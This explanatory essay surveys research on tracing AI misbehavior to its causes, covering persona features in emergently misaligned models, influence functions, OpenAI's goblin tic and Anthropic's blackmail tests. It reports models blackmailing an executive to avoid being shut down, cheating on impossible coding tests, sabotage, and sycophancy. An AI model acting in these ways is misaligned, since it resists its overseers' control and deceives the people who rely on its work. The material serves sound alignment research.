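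Ordinary training can reverse the misalignment too. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers still counted as misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5%. The toxic persona feature became less active as the misalignment declined, which fits its role as a mediator. This is weaker evidence than steering, though, because further training changes many things at once. In the model trained on health advice, the feature did not return to its original level even though the misbehavior was nearly gone.

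### The test in four open models

Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4o's activations, so Vetter and colleagues repeated the work on four models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions). They trained each on harmful medical, legal and computer-security answers. After this training, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on the matching good answers.

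They picked between 25 and 39 features per model from those with the largest shifts, based on descriptions of what each one responds to. They favored features for jailbreaks, manipulation, harm and mockery. About a fifth of the chosen features induced misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, which they call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning had produced at most 35% in that model. In Qwen, steering with the strongest feature made 16% of answers misaligned, less than the 21% to 27% produced by fine-tuning on bad answers.

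The 62% shows that the feature can cause the behavior in that model, but not how much of the fine-tuned model's misbehavior the feature causes. Nor does the comparison with 35% show that the feature explains more than the whole effect of the bad training, because the researchers chose the strength of the push to maximize misalignment, while fine-tuning raises the feature by whatever amount the training happens to produce.

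To check whether steering with a random feature would have the same effect, they randomly drew 50 features for each model from the pool with the largest shifts and tested them the same way. For each feature, they took the highest misalignment rate it reached within the 10% limit on incoherence.

| Model | Average for chosen features | Average for random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
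| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This comparison is demanding because the random features had also shifted a lot during bad training. Choosing features by what they seem to represent evidently helps, though most of the chosen ones still had little effect. The researchers report no such comparison for Gemma 3, so the study's most striking result lacks a baseline from the same model. Random features in Gemma 3 would probably fall far short of 62%, given how little they did in the other three models.

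### Inducing is not the same as suppressing

A feature that is very good at causing misalignment may not be good at removing it, as the results for three features in Gemma 3 show. The second column gives the misalignment rate when the feature is added to the aligned model. The last three columns give the rate when it is subtracted from models trained on harmful answers in each field.

| Feature | Added to aligned model | Subtracted: medical | Subtracted: legal | Subtracted: security |
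|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | about 0% | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Sarcastic Aside Generator | 11.3% | 22.5% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| AI Colonization Briefing | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

"AI Colonization Briefing" is a feature for science fiction about artificial intelligence and dystopian futures. It hardly induces misalignment, but it suppresses misalignment about as well as the jailbreak persona does, and much better in the legal model, where the jailbreak persona removes only 36% of the misalignment, compared with about 85% in the medical model.

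Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a feature works best when the feature matches the mechanism behind the particular model's misalignment. Adding a feature to an aligned model shows one way that model could go wrong, but the model trained on bad legal advice may have gone wrong in a different way. Someone who wants to repair the legal-advice model should give more weight to the subtraction test and run it on that model, since the results for the medical model would have been misleading.

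Strengthening features that bad training had weakened reduced misaligned answers here too, much as in OpenAI's experiments. In Llama's medical model, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut the rate of misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate from 27.5% to 1.25%.

A similar mismatch turned up in a study that used directions computed from averages instead of an autoencoder. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, worked with Qwen 2.5 32B. From a version that had trained on bad medical advice, they computed a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Ablating it at the most effective layers cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction made no difference. They also had a second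 direction, which they had built in the original model, without using answers from any model that narrow bad training had misaligned. Adding that one induced misalignment in all three models they tried it on, but ablating it from the medical model did not reduce misalignment at all. (The comparison is a little unfair to the second direction, because its most effective layer was the last one, where ablation can affect only the output.)

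A test of mediation should return the feature to its level after benign training, but subtracting a fixed amount can push it well below that level. Subtracting the science-fiction feature might suppress misalignment in Gemma 3 because the bad training had raised that feature, or because an unnaturally low level interferes with villainous talk regardless of its cause. The published rates are consistent with both explanations. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation is less open to this objection, and it left about half of the misalignment in place.

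### Searching the web for the features' origins

The toxic persona feature responds to fictional villains, which are common on the web. This suggests that the models learned such features in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might have produced these features. The four models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the researchers took one million web documents from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. They ran the documents through the models and, for each of 23 features that had induced misalignment, ranked the documents by the feature's average activity.

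The top documents for some features were stories and fan pages about dark, manipulative characters. For others, they were texts about domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse. The top documents for the sarcasm and jailbreak features covered many topics but shared a mocking tone or a focus on getting around restrictions. Much of the material came from blogs and opinion posts, and a good part of it was not harmful in itself.

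As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents do contain something relevant to it. For three of the features, the researchers also tested in three different ways whether the documents could make a model misbehave.

First, the researchers trained models on the raw documents, each as the reply to "Tell me about this". The models' output often looked like web pages instead of answers. For the second test, they had one language model write a question for each document and another tidy up the text while keeping its content and tone. The resulting models were still not coherently misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Finally, they had GPT-4o-mini read each document and write a new question and answer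 with the same themes and tone. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and just under 10% of its answers were incoherent.

To test whether any text that GPT-4o-mini wrote in this way would have had some effect, the researchers repeated the last procedure with randomly chosen documents. Gemma 3's figure fell from 10.4% to 4.0%, so the villainous content seems to account for more than half of the original figure. Gemma 2's fell from 6.3% to 3.8%. Pairs written from one model's documents also worked on the other model.

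The statistical evidence for this difference is reasonable but not overwhelming. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The odds were higher with the selected documents in all four comparisons, but only the comparison that gave 10.4% and 4.0% was significant by itself. Vetter and colleagues caution that the answers are not independent, since each model gave 30 answers to each of eight questions and they trained each model only once. They advise reading the result as evidence about these particular sets of answers.

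The human text failed where the synthetic text succeeded, so putting a question in front of a document was evidently not enough. The synthetic answers were written as replies from the start, and in a language model's own style. The experiment changed both at once, so it does not show which one mattered. Human-written answers to the same questions would help to separate the two effects, but the researchers did not have any.

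Wang and colleagues had earlier had a similar difficulty with human data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material that included vulnerable functions from real software, and the toxic persona feature barely responded. Misaligned answers appeared mostly in models that had also become incoherent. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, both misalignment and incoherence decreased. This hints that the style of the text matters, although the rewording mainly reduced incoherence rather than emergent misalignment.

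One interpretation, from Vetter and colleagues, is that the model learns a villainous persona in pretraining, as one of many characters it can write, and fine-tuning then attaches that persona to the assistant. Synthetic answers would do this efficiently because they resemble the assistant's own answers. A story about a villain would give the model more practice at writing villains but would not train it to answer users as one.

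The document search does not show that the models learned anything from these texts. The one million documents are a stand-in for the real pretraining data, and nobody outside the companies knows whether a particular page was in it. Even a page that was in it can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. Vetter and colleagues could not afford the direct test, which would be to pretrain a model without such documents and see whether the feature still forms. They also point out that they chose features partly subjectively, steered mainly at one layer per model, and relied on a language model as judge.

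### A feature can be older than the fault

The evidence that the features existed before the bad fine-tuning is much stronger than the evidence about which documents they came from. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, which has only been pretrained, and the toxic persona feature was already there. Steering with that feature also worked on the ordinary GPT-4o, which had not been trained on their bad advice, so that model's later layers must already have been able to turn this pattern into villainous text.

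Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, showed that the directions existed before the misalignment by extracting and saving them before he ran any experiments with misaligned models. He used the version of Qwen 2.5 14B that had already been trained as an assistant. He ran the model on the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from many such differences.

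Adding these directions to the unmodified model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Removing them from a misaligned model as it generated text eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Keeping them out throughout training had a far larger effect. Either the remaining misbehavior arises through other mechanisms in the model, or removing the directions during generation is too weak an intervention to stop it. Nadaf's measurements do not distinguish between these explanations, and they all come from one model.

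The model he started with had also been through assistant training, so the directions might date from then and not from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt have some evidence for pretraining. In the base model of Qwen 2.5 32B, before any assistant training, their direction could already be used to rank a misaligned answer and an aligned one correctly about 89% of the time. They also moved directions between models that shared only their pretraining. This induced misalignment in 2.8% of answers, against about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it held up on a second set of questions not used to find the direction (6.3% against 3.4%). They don't claim that ordinary human text produced the direction, since modern pretraining data may include text written by earlier assistants.

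So the feature and the misbehavior have different origins. The model learned to represent malicious characters during pretraining, or at least before the bad fine-tuning, but that alone did not make it a malicious assistant. The models that Vetter and colleagues trained on good advice started from the same weights as the misaligned ones and almost never gave a misaligned answer, so the fine-tuning data explains why one model recommends violence when the other doesn't. The older feature helps explain why training on bad medical advice leads to malicious behavior in general and not just to bad medical advice.

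The fine-tuning method may matter as well as the data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen 2.5 32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code using full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Over four runs of each, LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and full fine-tuning 0.3%. Only LoRA moved the model toward the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning can change the model enough to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, while LoRA has to rely on something the model already has. With bad medical advice, however, both methods produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. One of the four LoRA runs on insecure code also showed no effect, so results can differ even when the feature, data and method are the same.

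## How is a behavior traced to the data or reward that caused it?

Researchers studying emergent misalignment knew its training cause in advance because they had chosen the bad examples. But a company that notices a strange behavior in a released model has to work backward through many datasets and reward signals. It can start by checking where the behavior appears most often in use, which takes little work but only suggests where to search. Comparing the reward scores of answers with and without the behavior shows whether training encouraged it. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to it. Retraining without the suspected cause tests that cause directly but usually requires the most compute.

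OpenAI relied on clustering and reward scores when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### Looking for clusters in use

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few metaphors about goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word's use can rise that much while the word remains rare, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

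A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in mentions of the creatures. OpenAI noticed that they were especially common in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personality options. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have appeared more evenly across ChatGPT.

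A cluster like this can have causes other than training. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which could account for some of the mentions of goblins. Users also chose the personality themselves, and people who want a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. But neither would explain why the habit was also growing in answers without the Nerdy prompt.

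### Comparing reward scores for the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to go through answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compare those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. Comparing within a task matters because a hard task may earn low scores whatever words the model uses. For each reward signal and dataset, the quantity of interest is

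uplift = average reward with a creature word − average reward without one.

The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

This is better evidence than the cluster because it concerns the training itself, and a reward with a positive uplift makes creature words more common. OpenAI did not publish the uplift's size, but even a small difference in reward can have a large effect, as it did for the invented assistant that learned to agree with mistaken users.

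The reward in this comparison may have been responding to playfulness rather than to the words themselves, since answers with goblins in them are probably more playful throughout. Researchers could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again. The result would matter for the repair, because a reward for playfulness in general could produce a different tic next time.

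OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, both with and without that prompt. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights for both, so an update made for Nerdy answers can also change the others.

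The habit could also spread through reused answers. Playful answers earned high rewards, some of them contained a creature word, and the model began to write such answers more often. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made it still more likely to produce the tic. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

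We would expect this parallel rise if the habit transferred, but a separate cause that affected all answers equally would produce the same rise. OpenAI also did not estimate how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from reused answers.

### Estimating the influence of training examples

Searching the data for "goblin" works only because the habit involves a particular word. Influence functions can rank training examples by their estimated effect on any behavior that researchers can measure with a number.

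Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimize the average loss. If developers give one example z a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves slightly, and the model's behavior changes with it. The influence of z is the rate of that change:

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here φ measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful reply, and ∇φ is the direction of weight change that increases it fastest. ℓ is the loss on the training example z, so −∇ℓ is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and enlarges it where moving them would have little effect on that loss. An example therefore has a large positive influence if it pushes the weights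 toward more of the behavior in directions that barely raise the loss on the rest of the data.

For example, suppose a model's only weight is its guess for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error. The best guess is the mean, which is 4. H is 1, and the influence of the number 10 on the guess is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing one of five examples corresponds to ε = −1/5, so the formula predicts that the guess will fall by 6/5, or 1.2. It actually falls by 1.5, to 2.5. With thousands of numbers instead of five, the error in the predicted effect of removing one would be negligible.

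Influence functions come from statistics, where Frank Hampel described the influence curve in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with a billion weights, this matrix has a billion rows and a billion columns, which makes it too large to compute exactly. Roger Grosse and colleagues used a layer-by-layer approximation to apply the method to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

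Neural networks don't meet the formula's assumptions well. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and there may be many minima. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) cites earlier work in which the scores often failed to predict what happened when researchers removed an example and retrained. It argues that the scores instead estimate, roughly, what would happen if someone nudged the finished model away from one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. An investigator looking for the training cause needs to know how the model would have turned out if its training had been different.

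Later results are mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a small language model learns grammar, checked its influence scores by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. It cautions that the scores do not necessarily predict how large the effect of retraining will be. They can also miss a group of redundant examples, where removing any one makes no difference but removing all of them would.

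### Linking examples to internal features

Another weakness of influence functions is that they tend to pick out training examples that superficially resemble the test reply. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), one test reply encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and dining.

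As a remedy, Kowal and colleagues calculate each training example's influence on an internal feature instead of on a particular reply. In the formula, φ becomes v · a(x), where a(x) is the activation vector on a test prompt x and v is the feature's direction. The score then estimates how much training on an example would strengthen the feature. When they used a direction for "evil" on the revenge reply, the most influential examples were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

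This takes about as long as the ordinary method, or roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the work of approximating H. The researchers therefore derived two shortcuts. One measures how much further a training answer extends along v than the model's own answer to the same prompt:

v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)).

One method took 142 seconds, and the other, which leaves out the model's own answer, took 57. The faster method ranks texts by how strongly they activate the feature, much like the search for web documents behind the persona features. However, the model can learn nothing from a text that strongly activates a feature if it already writes that way.

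To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets, each half good and half bad, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Concept Influence worked better than the ordinary method on all four. The shortcuts did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as bad medical advice did, but the faster shortcut sometimes failed completely on a set of faulty math solutions.

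The results were different on real data. Training a model on a public collection of human-written conversations raised its score for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The fastest shortcut picked out the safest 5% of the data, and training on that alone gave a score of 0.8 without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions. These scores are all so low that the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would deal with a serious fault.

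The method works only if researchers choose a feature that produces the behavior. Otherwise, it will correctly identify the examples responsible for the chosen feature, but not the ones that caused the behavior.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used a related method to find training examples that affect features they shouldn't. They estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the relationship between a model's features and its refusals. One example, which taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog, also strengthened the association between refusal and a feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups. When the researchers retrained the model without examples that human reviewers had judged to be misdirected, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84%, a difference of nine answers on 200 test prompts. They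 trained each version only once and did not try removing the same number of examples at random, so the gain may have little to do with their method.

### Retraining without the suspect

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with random removal of training examples in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They scored every example with influence functions, removed a fifth of them, and trained again. To average out chance, they repeated each condition 12 times with different starting values and data orderings.

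| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores evidently contain information, since removing the same number of examples raised or lowered the misalignment rate depending on which examples were removed. But removing the fifth of the data with the worst scores left most of the misalignment in place. A developer who expected this to eliminate the misalignment might conclude that the scores had identified the wrong examples.

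The better explanation is that the remaining examples were enough by themselves. A random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as the full set. Because any one such batch is enough, removing one batch at a time will make all of them look harmless. (Hart and Honoré had to make an exception for this case, where two causes are each sufficient.) It therefore helps to train on a suspected batch alone as well as to test removing it. When Paulo and colleagues trained on a tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential gave one about 20 points lower.

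The researchers could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found similar redundancy in pretraining. They studied *induction heads*, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the formation of these heads, and repeating those examples sped it up. Removing or repeating random examples had no such effect. The influential texts were often highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. But they mostly affected how soon the heads formed, since the heads eventually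 became about equally strong in all the models. The heads also continued to develop when the researchers kept the model from learning from 95% of the examples during the period studied.

Frauen and colleagues note that developers often cannot retrain a large model for every candidate mixture of pretraining data, so they use small experiments or rules of thumb. Whether a small model can stand in for a large one seems to depend on what is being learned. Chen and colleagues made synthetic text based on the examples that most influenced a 14-million-parameter model, and this text also sped up the formation of induction heads in a model more than ten times larger.

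Paulo and colleagues found much less agreement between different models' influence scores for bad advice. Scores from different runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, while correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Copying a repeated pattern is useful to any language model, which may be why the same texts help different models learn it. There is less reason to expect every model to respond to the same piece of bad career advice.

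### When causes feed on one another

Training cases like the goblins are harder to trace than the bad career advice because the effect of one stage can become a cause in the next. The Nerdy reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers became fine-tuning data. Influence functions applied to GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would probably rank the goblin examples near the top, correctly identifying them as one cause. But if developers deleted those examples and kept the reward, later models could write new ones. If they removed only the reward, models trained on the examples would still learn the habit.

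Retraining can also give a misleading answer. Suppose the reward and the reused answers are each enough to sustain the habit. Removing either one alone would then change little, although together they are responsible for all of it. To see this, researchers would have to train at least four versions of the model: one with both causes, one with only the reward, one with only the reused answers, and one with neither.

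Inferring the cause from the behavior is also risky, because different rewards can produce the same behavior. A critical essay, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI suspected a combination of those ratings and other changes. A model trained without user ratings could learn the same flattery from paid raters who prefer agreement, so its replies alone may not reveal the cause.

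Emergent misalignment can come from different kinds of training data, such as insecure code and bad advice. Examining a model's internals may help identify which kind caused it. Li and colleagues found that ablating a model's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but ablating a direction from a version of the same base model trained on insecure code made it more misaligned. Similar misbehavior can therefore depend on different internal directions in models trained on different data.

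### Three remedies for the goblins

*Curing* a model means changing it to remove a bad tendency. *Correcting its pipeline* means changing the data, rewards or procedures so that later models don't acquire it. Developers can do either without the other. In the goblin case, the correction came too late for a model already in training.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. Retiring the personality removed the system prompt under which most of the goblin mentions appeared, but did not by itself change the model's weights. Any tendency GPT-5.4 had to mention creatures without that prompt would have remained.

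OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered examples containing them out of the training data. It had to do both because answers reused as training data had become a separate cause of the behavior. However, if the reward had been favoring a broader style, a filter for particular words would not catch a new tic.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the correction did not fix the behavior in that model. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This is good evidence that the behavior no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

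OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it prohibited talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. This suppresses the model's habit of mentioning creatures only when the prompt includes the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want to "let the creatures run free", which implies that the model still has the habit.

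OpenAI called the reward the root cause. The evidence is strong by the standards of such investigations, because the cluster, the reward scores, the spread during training and the contents of the fine-tuning data are all consistent with that explanation. But OpenAI did not publish an experiment in which it trained the same model without the Nerdy reward, or without the reused answers, and measured how often it mentioned goblins. A drop in a later model would be weaker evidence, since successive models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also did not identify an internal feature that mediates the habit, so nobody outside the company knows whether the goblins in Nerdy answers and the goblins in Codex come from the same mechanism.

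## What do the two kinds of explanation say about the same failure?

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward but did not name a feature that mediates the habit. Anthropic researchers have published both kinds of explanation for one failure of the company's Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, the models blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down. A paper from April 2026 links this behavior to an internal pattern that represents desperation. A report from May 2026, by a largely different group, attributes it to a gap in safety training.

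### The blackmail tests

Anthropic published the tests in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, the researchers tell it that its primary goal is to serve American interests. The emails show that an executive named Kyle Johnson will replace Alex later that day with a system that has a different goal, and that Johnson is having an affair.

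The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail would seem the only way to prevent the replacement. In the emails, employees had already tried to change Johnson's mind, nobody could reach the chief executive or the board, and Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real case when it published them.

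Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79. When the prompt gave the model no goal and described a replacement with the same aims, the counts fell to 86, 0 and 25. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, none of the 16 models tested blackmailed anyone. These comparisons identify what in the prompt triggers the blackmail, but not what happens inside the model between the prompt and the blackmail, or why training produced a model that responds this way.

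### The internal account

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for features that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who experiences that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m(e) is the average for emotion e and m̄ is the average over all the emotions, the vector for that emotion is

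v(e) = m(e) − m̄.

They then removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because those directions probably reflect something else.

The researchers tested whether the vectors respond to meaning or only to emotional words by giving the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain and changing only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. They also used the vectors to steer the model's choices between activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made it choose the activity less often.

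The blackmail experiment used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version rarely blackmails anyone. According to Anthropic's summary (2026), also titled *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. It became active again as the model reasoned about its position, then spiked as the model noted that seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. The activity returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

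Without steering, this version resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector or weakening the "nervous" one raised the rate, while adding the "calm" vector lowered it. A moderate amount of "anger" also raised it, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A feature's effect on a behavior can evidently change direction as the feature gets stronger, so testing at a single strength can mislead.

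The "desperate" vector affects cheating as well as blackmail. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, such as adding up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The vector's activity rose with each failed attempt and fell once the model had found a trick that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Adding "desperate" increased this cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters, whereas adding "desperate" sometimes produced just as much cheating in composed, methodical prose, with no sign of desperation in the model's written reasoning.

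The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, dispute Anthropic's term "functional emotions". Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, but they argue that the vectors only influence what the model generates, as any other feature of the context would. They think Anthropic may have found representations of emotion *concepts*. Such representations would be enough for the causal claim, because a representation of what desperate people do can lead to blackmail whether or not it resembles an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

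Steering shows that the "desperate" vector can raise the blackmail rate, but not how much of the original 22% depends on it.

Anthropic reports that the model's emotion vectors come from pretraining, and that later training shaped when they become active. A model predicts human writing better if it represents desperation, because desperate characters act differently from calm ones. This explains why the model represents desperation, but not why its safety training didn't stop desperation from leading to blackmail.

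### The training account

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of the Claude 4 models' behavior in the blackmail test. The safety training might have accidentally encouraged the behavior. The behavior might have been a bad generalization from other training, such as training for coding ability. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on habits from pretraining in situations the training did not cover. The paper concludes that the third was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tool use, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and sends emails.

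To test the first hypothesis, they gave a smaller model more safety training and measured how often it misbehaved. The rate fell, whereas it should have risen if that training had been rewarding blackmail. Anthropic's shorter public version, also called *Teaching Claude why*, describes the drop in one such run as slight and says it leveled off early. This is good evidence against the first hypothesis but weak evidence against the second, because these runs concentrated on safety data and the second hypothesis attributes the misbehavior to the rest of training. The direct test of the second would be to train with and without the suspect coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues describe such comparisons as part of their usual procedure.

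The third hypothesis has more direct support from an experiment with names. In another test scenario, where the model has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had attached good behavior to a character called Claude, and that under another name the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. (The AI in the 2025 blackmail test was called Alex, which may have raised the rates there.) But Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehavior.

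The researchers also tried to change the pretraining habits themselves. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves in line with Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and act. Few if any of the stories resembled the tests. This model and a comparison model then received the same chat training, and the model trained on the stories misbehaved less. With a much larger collection, which added documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

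A final experiment changed only the setting of the safety exercises. The researchers added descriptions of tools the model never needed and made the system prompts more varied. The model then improved somewhat faster on the tests, as we would expect if it had failed partly because safety training looked too different from agentic work.

### Comparing the remedies

Kutasov and colleagues tried several other sets of training data on Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

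| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also gives good reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined an opportunity to misbehave that closely resembled those in the tests. For the second set, the researchers generated the replies with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, then deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaved acceptably in both sets, but in the second it spent more effort explaining its ethical obligations.

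In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses act more freely without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks and says that the operations team and the company's leadership should decide. This small set matched the best result from the test-like scenarios, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. The risk of training on test-like scenarios is that the improvement may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic used them for Sonnet 4.5, which almost stopped blackmailing but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

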